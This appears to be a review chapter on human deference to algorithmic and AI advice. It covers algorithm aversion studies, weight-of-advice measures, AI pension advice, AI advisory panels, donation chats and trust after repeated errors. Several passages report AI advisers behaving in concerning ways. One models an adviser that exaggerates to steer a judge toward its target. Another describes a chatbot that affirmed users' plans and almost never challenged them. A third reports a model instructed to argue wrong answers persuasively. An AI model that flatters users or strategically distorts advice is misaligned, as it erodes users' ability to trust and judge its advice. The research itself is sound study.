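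In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments to find out when people turn down a better algorithm. In one, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They predicted how successful real past students had been, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

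One group of participants made 15 practice predictions and learned after each one how the student had done. A second group saw the model's predictions and the outcomes, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

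People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. In two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants ranked U.S. states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as theirs, but seeing it perform still made people less likely to choose it. The same happened when 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain the effect. Of the people who saw both forecasters perform, 83 percent saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

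People lost less confidence in their own predictions after seeing mistakes than they did in the model's. In the admissions experiment, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Their confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without results and 2.47 after seeing their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this with driving, where someone who picks a slow route thinks little of it but may stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

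Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had told participants it was sophisticated and it then missed by about 23 percentiles on average. That explains why people rated it lower, but not why they chose a worse forecaster. In the admissions task, people could easily have overlooked the model's advantage, because their own average error was about 27 percentiles and they saw the outcomes one at a time. The advantage was much easier to see in the airline task, and the evidence of aversion there is a little weaker. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results, but in the smaller one the difference was not significant.

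Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. When people must choose one forecaster, even a slight preference for the human counts as complete rejection of the model. These experiments can therefore make people look more hostile to algorithms than experiments that measure how much weight people give to advice.

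### A little control over the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) suspected that people dislike an algorithm's rigidity because they think humans are better at spotting exceptions. If so, people should accept an algorithm more readily when they can correct it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, published in a journal in 2018, reports three studies that tested this. The figures below come from an earlier draft, which describes four studies in more detail.

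In one of these studies, 288 people predicted high school students' scores on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it.

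The amount of control hardly mattered. The table shows what happened when the researchers gave 816 people different limits on the same task.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change among those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

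People who were allowed to adjust the model's recommendations by up to 2 percentiles could change almost nothing, and they used only two thirds of that allowance. In a later experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again. So people who are allowed to edit each recommendation slightly could feel in charge of decisions that the recommendations almost entirely determine.

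The draft also allows a rough comparison between choosing an algorithm and taking its advice. In the test-score study, one group saw the model's prediction for each student and could use it as much as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for people who didn't see its predictions. If the two groups would have made similar predictions unaided, seeing the model's predictions reduced the average difference by about 56 percent. The same calculation gives 67 percent for an airline task with 1,040 people.

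These figures aren't true WOAs, because nobody recorded an initial estimate and the comparison ignores direction. Some people in the unaided group had also chosen to be paid according to the model's predictions, so they had little reason to predict carefully, which would widen the gap. Even so, about two thirds of people refused to delegate the test-score task to the model, while people who could use it as advice apparently gave it more than half the weight.

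### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues measured weight directly in a photograph task. The average WOA was 0.45 among people who thought an algorithm had calculated the advice from other people's guesses, and 0.30 among those who thought the same number was simply other people's average guess. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.42 (0.15/0.36). The label made a similar difference in other tasks, as the table shows.

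| Task | People | WOA, "algorithm" | WOA, human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Guess a person's weight (students) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether a stranger would like a potential date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Visual estimate, with details of how the advice was produced | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

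Logg and colleagues showed 119 specialist researchers the materials for the dating experiment and offered them a bonus for accurately predicting the outcome. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.12 less.

"Appreciation" overstates how much people used the algorithm's advice, since their WOA was below one half. In the experiment with 671 people, the human adviser was one randomly chosen participant, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314. If people's errors are independent, the best weights are about 0.5 for the single participant and almost 1 for the algorithm. People gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so by that standard they underweighted both, and the algorithm by more.

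### How the two results fit together

Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, so they should be compared with the participants in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments who saw no results. Logg and colleagues point out that those participants either preferred the model or were indifferent. Dietvorst's experiments showed the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though later papers often cited them as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

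People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, told them nothing about anyone's past accuracy, and asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own opinion. These participants chose before making an estimate, so they had no number of their own to defend.

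In the draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 47 percent of participants chose the model's predictions over their own on the airline task. The researchers had told them that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and just knowing this may have put them off. But they also had to commit to their choice for 20 predictions, while Logg's participants made only one, so that difference could also explain the gap between the two results.

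The same person can appear to favor algorithms when an experiment measures how much weight they give advice, but appear averse to them when it makes them choose between estimates. Suppose a judge gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's advice a weight of 0.30. In Logg's experiment, this would count as algorithm appreciation. But the judge still gives their own estimate more weight than the algorithm's, so they might keep their own if forced to choose between the two. In Dietvorst's experiment, that choice would count as aversion.

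People don't always turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. They still preferred the system after seeing it err. How much less weight people give an algorithm after a mistake probably depends on how bad the mistake looks and what they expected, but Logg's experiments didn't vary either factor.

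### Professionals who ignored everyone

Logg and colleagues also tested whether experience changes the result. They recruited 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the U.S. government, and 301 people online. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the EU by July 2017.

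The online participants gave more weight to advice they attributed to an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, on average less than the 0.30 that Logg and colleagues treat as typical. They resisted advice in general, not algorithms in particular, which fits the earlier finding that confident people take less advice. Sex may also explain a little of this resistance, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, and men take slightly less advice.

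The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online group's when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for the two outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

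I find this evidence weaker than the weight results because it depends on three events. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, where lower is better. It had given the sanctions a 12 percent chance, and they came three days before the deadline. Its average of 0.68 is worse than someone would get by answering 50 percent every time. If Tesla had delivered about 3,800 more cars, the advice would have scored 1.28 on that question too, and ignoring it might have looked wise. The professionals may be wrong to dismiss advice, but three forecasts are too few to show how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

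### Which tasks people will leave to AI

The tasks in these experiments were mostly impersonal estimates. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, looked for a rule that covers a wider range. They pooled 163 studies that compared people's reactions to AI and to humans in 93 situations, such as diagnosing cancer or screening job applicants. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), an account by the university of one of the researchers, puts the total at more than 82,000 reactions. (A press release calls them participants, but the groups in the supplement add up to only about 38,000 people, so many people probably reacted more than once.)

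Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. Coders rated the situations on both conditions. The table shows the average preference in each combination when the researchers split the ratings at the median. A positive d means that people preferred AI, and the last column gives the range in which the effects in about 80 percent of new studies should fall.

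| AI seems more capable | Task seems to need personal tailoring | d | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| No | Yes | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| No | No | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does these at least as well as people, because they want to be treated as individuals. Running an experiment with human participants isn't very personal, but people don't think AI is good at it.

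Results vary widely around these averages. All four ranges include zero, so a new study of an impersonal task at which AI seems superior could still find aversion. A separate analysis left out eight outliers and divided the situations among the four combinations differently. It gave 0.27 where AI seemed more capable and the task impersonal, again the only combination in which people preferred AI, and −0.47 for the combination in the last row.

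Part of the account is nearly obvious, since people will prefer whichever adviser they think is better. The more informative claim is that superior ability isn't enough when the task feels personal. Qin and colleagues also tried describing tasks by how much logic or emotion they involve, alone or together with their original ratings, and none of these combinations predicted a preference for AI. So not every plausible description of the tasks predicts that preference.

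The pool includes the 2015 and 2019 experiments, but most of its studies measured trust, fairness or willingness to use a service, not WOA. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that people were more favorable to AI in their attitudes than in their behavior. A survey in which executives say they welcome AI recommendations may therefore overstate how much they use them.

### Has aversion faded?

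Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21). Reactions were worst in areas such as transportation and public safety and better in business and management. Reactions also became less negative over time, especially when people judged AI's performance or competence, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. More realistic studies found smaller effects, which suggests that some of the aversion came from asking people about imaginary situations.

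The trend toward greater acceptance of AI may not result from better systems, because it compares different studies, and later researchers may have asked about more familiar products and easier tasks. Familiarity could also reduce aversion even if the systems had not improved. The average is also a poor guide to particular cases, because an effect near zero could combine strong preferences in both directions.

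The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted more negatively to robots than to AI assistants or mere algorithms, while MIT Sloan's account of Qin and colleagues reports more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. The two analyses share only some of their studies, and robots vary widely, from those that bring food to restaurant tables to those that drive cars. I wouldn't rely on either result about robots until someone reconciles them.

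The capability account suggests that people will accept better AI systems for impersonal tasks such as sales forecasts but not for personal ones such as career advice, unless they also come to think that AI understands their circumstances. In the table, impersonal tasks go from −0.70 when AI seems less capable to 0.20 when it seems more capable, while personal tasks go only from −0.40 to −0.36. The prediction assumes that people will change as these comparisons between tasks suggest. *From Tools to Agents*, a third meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang with 287 effects and more than 119,000 people, also treats capability as one of the main influences on acceptance, but considers AI both as a tool and as an agent that acts with some independence.

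The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about conversational models, which can adapt an answer to a person's situation. Someone who regards such a system as personal might no longer resist its advice on tasks where people have resisted AI.

### A weight that hardly changes

Whether people favor algorithms or humans may matter less than whether they can tell when to follow an algorithm. An algorithm can predict better on average and still lack information that a person has. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes that people handle this badly because they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, with the same weight every time. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting.

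Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a shop will sell 1,000 umbrellas in an ordinary week, while the manager, working alone, would predict 900. The next week, a festival will add 300 sales, and only the manager knows about it. The algorithm still predicts 1,000, and the manager predicts 1,200. The table shows what happens if the manager always gives the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.5.

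| Week | Algorithm | Manager alone | Average | True sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Festival | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

In the ordinary week, the manager has nothing to add and should adopt the algorithm's number. In the festival week, averaging discards half of what the manager knows about the festival. No single weight works in both weeks. The manager would do better to start from the algorithm's 1,000 and add 300 for the festival, which keeps the manager's weaker guess about ordinary sales out of the forecast.

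Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products and let them see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards giving the algorithm a constant weight. They relied on it too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

Averaging WOA over many questions would hide this mistake. A manager with an average of 0.5 could be following the algorithm in ordinary weeks and overruling it during festivals, or moving halfway toward its advice every time. Telling these apart requires knowing how the weight changes with the manager's private information, and most experiments on algorithm labels don't vary that information.

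The researchers then tried two remedies. Telling people which factors the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25 percent, even when they couldn't see how the algorithm combined those factors. Presumably people could then work out what it had missed. Encouraging people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, reduced error by 34 percent.

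The person who directs an AI-run organization may know less than its systems about sales or costs, but usually knows more about their own wishes. If they give every recommendation about the same weight, they will defer too much on the questions where that knowledge matters most. A list of what each recommendation takes into account might help, as it did with the product forecasts, because the person could see which of their wishes the organization had left out.

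## How much weight does advice from a conversational AI model get?

People who read one recommendation from a conversational AI model move about two fifths of the way towards it, close to the average for advice in general. The best measurement comes from an experiment on pension savings. In other experiments, people switched answers about twice as often when three AI advisers agreed as when one of them dissented. An AI adviser also earned far higher ratings than a human one but did not change how much people gave to charity.

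### Two portfolios from the same information

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Each divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products after reading a table of past returns and risks. Participants then saw a recommendation next to their own allocation and could revise their choices. A computer simulated how the final portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (at most about $20).

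The recommendations came from two OpenAI models that were among the best available in spring 2024, when the experiment ran. Both models were given the same table as participants, but they produced different portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo put half of the money into two risky products. GPT-4o spread it over ten products and put 40 percent into the two safest. The researchers had asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Different users of either model would therefore often have received different portfolios.

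The researchers assigned the aggressive or the conservative portfolio at random. Participants knew that an AI system had produced it, but not which system. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Participants did not chat with a model, so the experiment measures how people respond to a model's output rather than to a conversation.

### Pass-through, step by step

To illustrate pass-through, suppose savers choose only what share of their pension to hold in stocks. A randomly chosen half see a recommendation of 60 percent, and the other half see 20 percent. Afterwards, the first group holds 45 percent in stocks on average and the second holds 30 percent. The recommendations differ by 40 points and the final choices by 15, so the pass-through is 15/40, or about 0.38.

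This isolates deference because random assignment should make prior preferences and second thoughts about the same in both groups. The recommendation is the only systematic difference between them, so only it can explain the 15 points. The calculation doesn't need an initial estimate, although having one makes the result more precise.

With eleven products, the two recommendations differ in ten places at once. Choi and colleagues therefore draw a line between the two portfolios, with the conservative one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1, and find the point on the line that is closest to each participant's portfolio:

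position = sum of (aggressive share − conservative share) × (participant's share − conservative share) / sum of (aggressive share − conservative share)²

Both sums run over the eleven products, and products the two models disagreed about more count for more. Pass-through is the average final position of people who saw the aggressive portfolio minus the average for people who saw the conservative one. After adjusting for where participants started, Choi and colleagues found a pass-through of 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43).

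WOA also extends to decisions with many parts, where it measures how far a revision moves towards the recommendation and leaves out movement in other directions. But it can mistake an unrelated change for deference. Suppose a saver ignores the recommended portfolio, first putting everything into the safest product and then, on reflection, moving half of it into the second safest. The WOA is still 0.51 if the saver saw the aggressive portfolio and 0.68 if they saw the conservative one, because any step away from holding a single product is partly a step towards every diversified portfolio. The change adds nothing to pass-through, because it leaves the saver at −0.44 on the line between the two recommendations.

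The experiment shows this overlap too. On the researchers' measure of distance, participants ended up 0.11 closer to the recommendation they had seen and 0.03 closer to the one they had not seen.

Pass-through has the opposite weakness, because it misses the effect of whatever the two recommendations have in common. Both models recommended putting at least 10 percent into each of the same three products and nothing into a fourth. Any effect of that shared advice would appear in both groups, so comparing them can't detect it. Pass-through may therefore understate how much people deferred to the advice as a whole, while WOA may overstate it. The two estimates are close here, with an average WOA of 0.41, counting people who changed nothing as 0.

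### What people took from the advice

The table shows how much the two recommendations differed on several portfolio features and how much of each difference appeared in people's final choices.

| Feature | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
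| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Share in very-high-risk products | 20 points | 8.1 points | 40% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

So an employee who happened to get GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio ended up, on average, with 8 percentage points more of their pension in the riskiest products than one who got GPT-4o's. The advice made no detectable difference to the Sharpe ratio, which measures the extra return a portfolio earns for each unit of risk. Choi and colleagues assumed that the products' returns were uncorrelated, and the two recommendations swap places in the Sharpe ratio ranking if the correlation is 0.2. The choice between the portfolios depended largely on how much risk a person wants to take, so there is no best weight to compare with the 0.37.

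Of the 400 participants, 81 percent revised their portfolio, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, those who revised moved about halfway to it (a WOA of 0.51). Close to half of a typical revision, measured by its squared length, went in directions the model hadn't suggested.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. After deciding, 27 percent of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, and only 3 percent were right. Participants who wrongly believed this moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. They changed their portfolios as much as the others did, but less of the change was towards the advice. Some of them may have formed the belief after deciding, to justify their choice.

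The written rationale made no detectable difference. Pass-through was 0.41 with it and 0.32 without it, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). But the standard errors imply the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.22, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The rationale was also a fixed paragraph about diversification and stability, whereas a person using a chatbot can ask why it recommends a particular product.

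All participants saw AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have had more influence. It also covers only a single recommendation, so it can't show what people do after an assistant has been repeatedly wrong.

### A company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert

Liu and Sinchaisri did compare sources, in the forecasting experiment described earlier, where two ways of averaging ranked the sources differently. The 69 participants were recruited through a university course. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labeled it as coming from a company-style decision system (the enterprise AI), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The table adds the uncertainty around the fitted weights.

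| Label on the advice | Fitted weight | 95% confidence interval | Average of individual WOAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The measures differ in how much weight they show people giving the advice, as well as in how they rank the sources. People mostly followed the enterprise AI according to the fitted weight, which mainly reflects the largest disagreements, but mostly kept their own forecasts according to the average WOA. The three intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't show a preference for any source.

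When participants saw both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own forecast. The two AIs' combined weight of 0.65 was the same as the enterprise AI's weight when participants saw only its recommendation. This matches the earlier finding that judges give other people's opinions about the same total weight however many there are, although the one-source and two-source rounds used different forecasting tasks.

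People often skipped a second opinion when getting it took effort. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within eight or ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25 percent when it had ten. Some tried and ran out of time. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained the recommendation and only three obtained it every time. The codes got longer as the game went on, so fatigue may explain some of the decline.

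The paper's main contribution is a mathematical model of an adviser who wants the judge's final decision to match a particular target and knows how much weight the judge gives to advice. Suppose a judge's own estimate is 100, the adviser wants a final answer of 120, and the judge gives advice a weight of 0.4. An honest recommendation of 120 would produce only 108, but a recommendation of 150 would produce 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120. A judge who always discounts advice by the same amount is therefore no safer from an adviser who knows this than a judge who accepts advice in full.

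A second source of advice, such as a personal AI, makes it harder for an adviser to steer the judge, but only if the adviser can't tell whether the judge will use it. In the model, the adviser can predict what the personal AI will recommend. If the judge never consults the AI, the adviser ignores it. If the judge always consults it, the adviser exaggerates in the opposite direction by just enough to cancel its influence. Either way, the adviser gets exactly the decision it wants. If the judge consults the AI only sometimes, no single recommendation leads to that decision both with and without the AI's advice, so the adviser can't steer the judge as precisely.

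The researchers tried a simple version of this strategy to steer participants toward the truth. If the personal AI's forecast was too high, the enterprise AI's was too low by the same amount, and vice versa. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. The adjustment would have worked perfectly only for people who gave both AIs equal weight and ignored their own forecast.

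### Advice from a panel of AIs

An adviser can also gain influence if other advisers agree with it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions of one of three kinds. They predicted whether an American in a 1990s census earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, saw predictions with written explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again.

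The advice came from decision trees, simple statistical models that work through a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o only put the main reasons for each tree's answer into a sentence or two. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent, compared with 64 percent for the participants' first answers.

Three advisers helped more than one on two tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64 to 68 percent. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

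A panel could be more accurate than a single adviser. If advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of five is right 84 percent of the time. Trees that learn from the same 500 cases probably share many errors, so the real majorities were likely less accurate than this.

The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. The table covers people with three advisers. The middle columns show how often people switched to the panel's answer after first disagreeing with it, and the last two show how often people kept a correct answer when the panel's majority was wrong.

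| Task | Switched, panel unanimous | Switched, panel split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct answer, panel split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser roughly halved the switching and made people much better at keeping a correct answer. When one of five advisers dissented, people were still more accurate after the advice than before it on all three tasks. When the panel split three to two, the advice didn't improve accuracy on any task, and some participants wrote that the disagreement confused them.

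Deferring to a unanimous panel can be reasonable. Three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time are right 93 percent of the time when they all agree. But unanimity is much weaker evidence if their errors overlap, and the participants had no way to check whether they did. Three copies of one model would agree nearly all the time and might look as convincing as three independent advisers.

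Tsuchiya and Baba describe the effect as pressure to conform, but participants reported little pressure. Their average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of nine groups. Some wrote that repeated opinions felt pushy, while others said the majority seemed more likely to be right. The second explanation fits most of the results, since people can defer heavily to a panel without feeling pushed. In a further study with 88 people, presenting the three advisers in a more human-like way made them seem more useful on some tasks but did not raise the average pressure.

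Each of these questions had two possible answers, one of them correct. People had to pick one, so the experiment could not test whether AI advice makes them less willing to say "I don't know".

### Advisers who share a person's values

Many personal decisions have no correct answer, and people may judge an adviser by whether it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated what an AI recommends from why it recommends it. They measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain with a standard questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

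In one dilemma, a friend's birthday party falls on the evening before a big presentation. The researchers assumed that someone who values caring for others more than achievement would prefer to go. One adviser recommended going because being there shows care for the friend. Another also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

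Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. That adviser got 40 percent of the choices, compared with 31 percent for the one that matched both their decision and their reasons and 29 percent for the one that matched only their decision.

This seems to conflict with the finding that judges neglect the advice furthest from their own view. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to show them an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about. A simpler possibility is that some participants wanted to stay home and so agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do.

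Nobody recorded decisions both before and after the advice, so the study can't show whether the preferred adviser changed any minds. An adviser that reasons from a person's own values would have a good chance of changing their mind, though, because they can't reject the recommendation simply by rejecting the values behind it.

The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. The adviser that shared only the participants' reasons lost its lead, and none of the three was reliably ahead. The share of participants who wanted no adviser was 12 percent when they would only consult one, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks,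 so the rise from 12 to 38 percent reflects the adviser's role rather than the subject. People who held their values more strongly were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. All the choices were hypothetical.

### Two donation experiments

Two studies from 2026 measured how AI advice affects donations and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

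Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, with an average score of 5.64 out of 7 against 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found its advice more convincing. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences could all be due to chance. The results are consistent with the AI having changed donations by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice.

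In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The most likely reason for the difference is the AI's goal. Canvassers try to raise money, and a system that competes with them presumably does too. Maier and colleagues told their model only that a user would ask for advice about a donation and that it should stay on topic. They gave the human advisers similar instructions, and didn't ask the model or the advisers to increase donations.

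The AI's recommendations support this explanation. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations, it named an amount 64 percent of the time, and the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the person it was talking to.

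Advice that is close to what people already intend to do can't change their decisions much. Someone who would have given £30, the average without advice, and who moves 0.4 of the way towards a recommendation of £37 gives about £33. The experiment was too small to detect an increase of £3, so people may have given the AI's advice an ordinary amount of weight without a detectable change in the average donation. Advice that raised some donations and lowered others could also leave the average unchanged. Since the researchers didn't randomize the amount the AI recommended, nobody can calculate a pass-through from these data.

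The AI's tendency to agree may also have improved its ratings. Participants found both AI and human advisers less manipulative when the advisers agreed with them. But among people who talked to the AI, agreement correlated only weakly with trust (0.22), so other qualities probably mattered more. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it gave facts and reasons far more often. Only 64 percent of the people who talked to a human believed they were doing so, but the main results were the same among those who did.

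The studies also used different comparisons. Maier and colleagues compared the AI with untrained participants and with no advice, while Hackenburg and colleagues' ratio compares it with professionals. A ratio doesn't show how much money was raised. If canvassers raised an extra £1 per person and the AI raised an extra £3, the AI would be three times as effective, but an experiment the size of Maier and colleagues' would probably have missed the effect.

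## Does deference grow when the same adviser is consulted repeatedly?

Experiments give little sign that people defer more to an adviser just because they consult it repeatedly. When people learn how accurate the advice was, their deference follows the adviser's record, and it falls more easily than it rises. Without that feedback, deference stays at about its starting level, which is high for conversational AI models. But even with a constant weight on advice, a person could end up far from their original view if each revised answer becomes the starting point for the next round.

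### Reputations with feedback

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

This unevenness can be reasonable. Suppose a judge thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or poor (right 60 percent of the time). A correct answer raises the chance that the adviser is good only from 50 to 60 percent, because poor advisers are usually right too. A wrong answer lowers it to 20 percent, and the adviser then needs four correct answers in a row to bring it back above 50. If the judge expected most advisers to be wrong, a correct answer would be more informative than a wrong one.

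Something similar happens with conversational AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for about a minute each and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's initial answer.

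In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the assistant was always right, the share of students who adopted its answer after it disagreed with them rose from 80 percent in the first conversation to 95 percent in the fourth. The share fell from 77 to 54 percent when the assistant was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 percent when it was always wrong. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same but without feedback, and the share did not change systematically over the conversations.

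For the fifth conversation, these two experiments used a question the student had felt unsure about. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them out of a right answer. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
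|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, the assistant's record made a large difference. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 48 percent in the last row is not significantly higher than the 38 percent. Even with feedback, 61 percent of unsure students adopted the answer of an assistant they had seen fail every time, though the researchers estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

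Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. The hints persuaded fewer people, but a good record also raised the share who followed them from 6 to 25 percent when students had feedback. So students may have learned how well the assistant's answers predicted the truth, as they might with a weather forecast, without building up trust through conversation.

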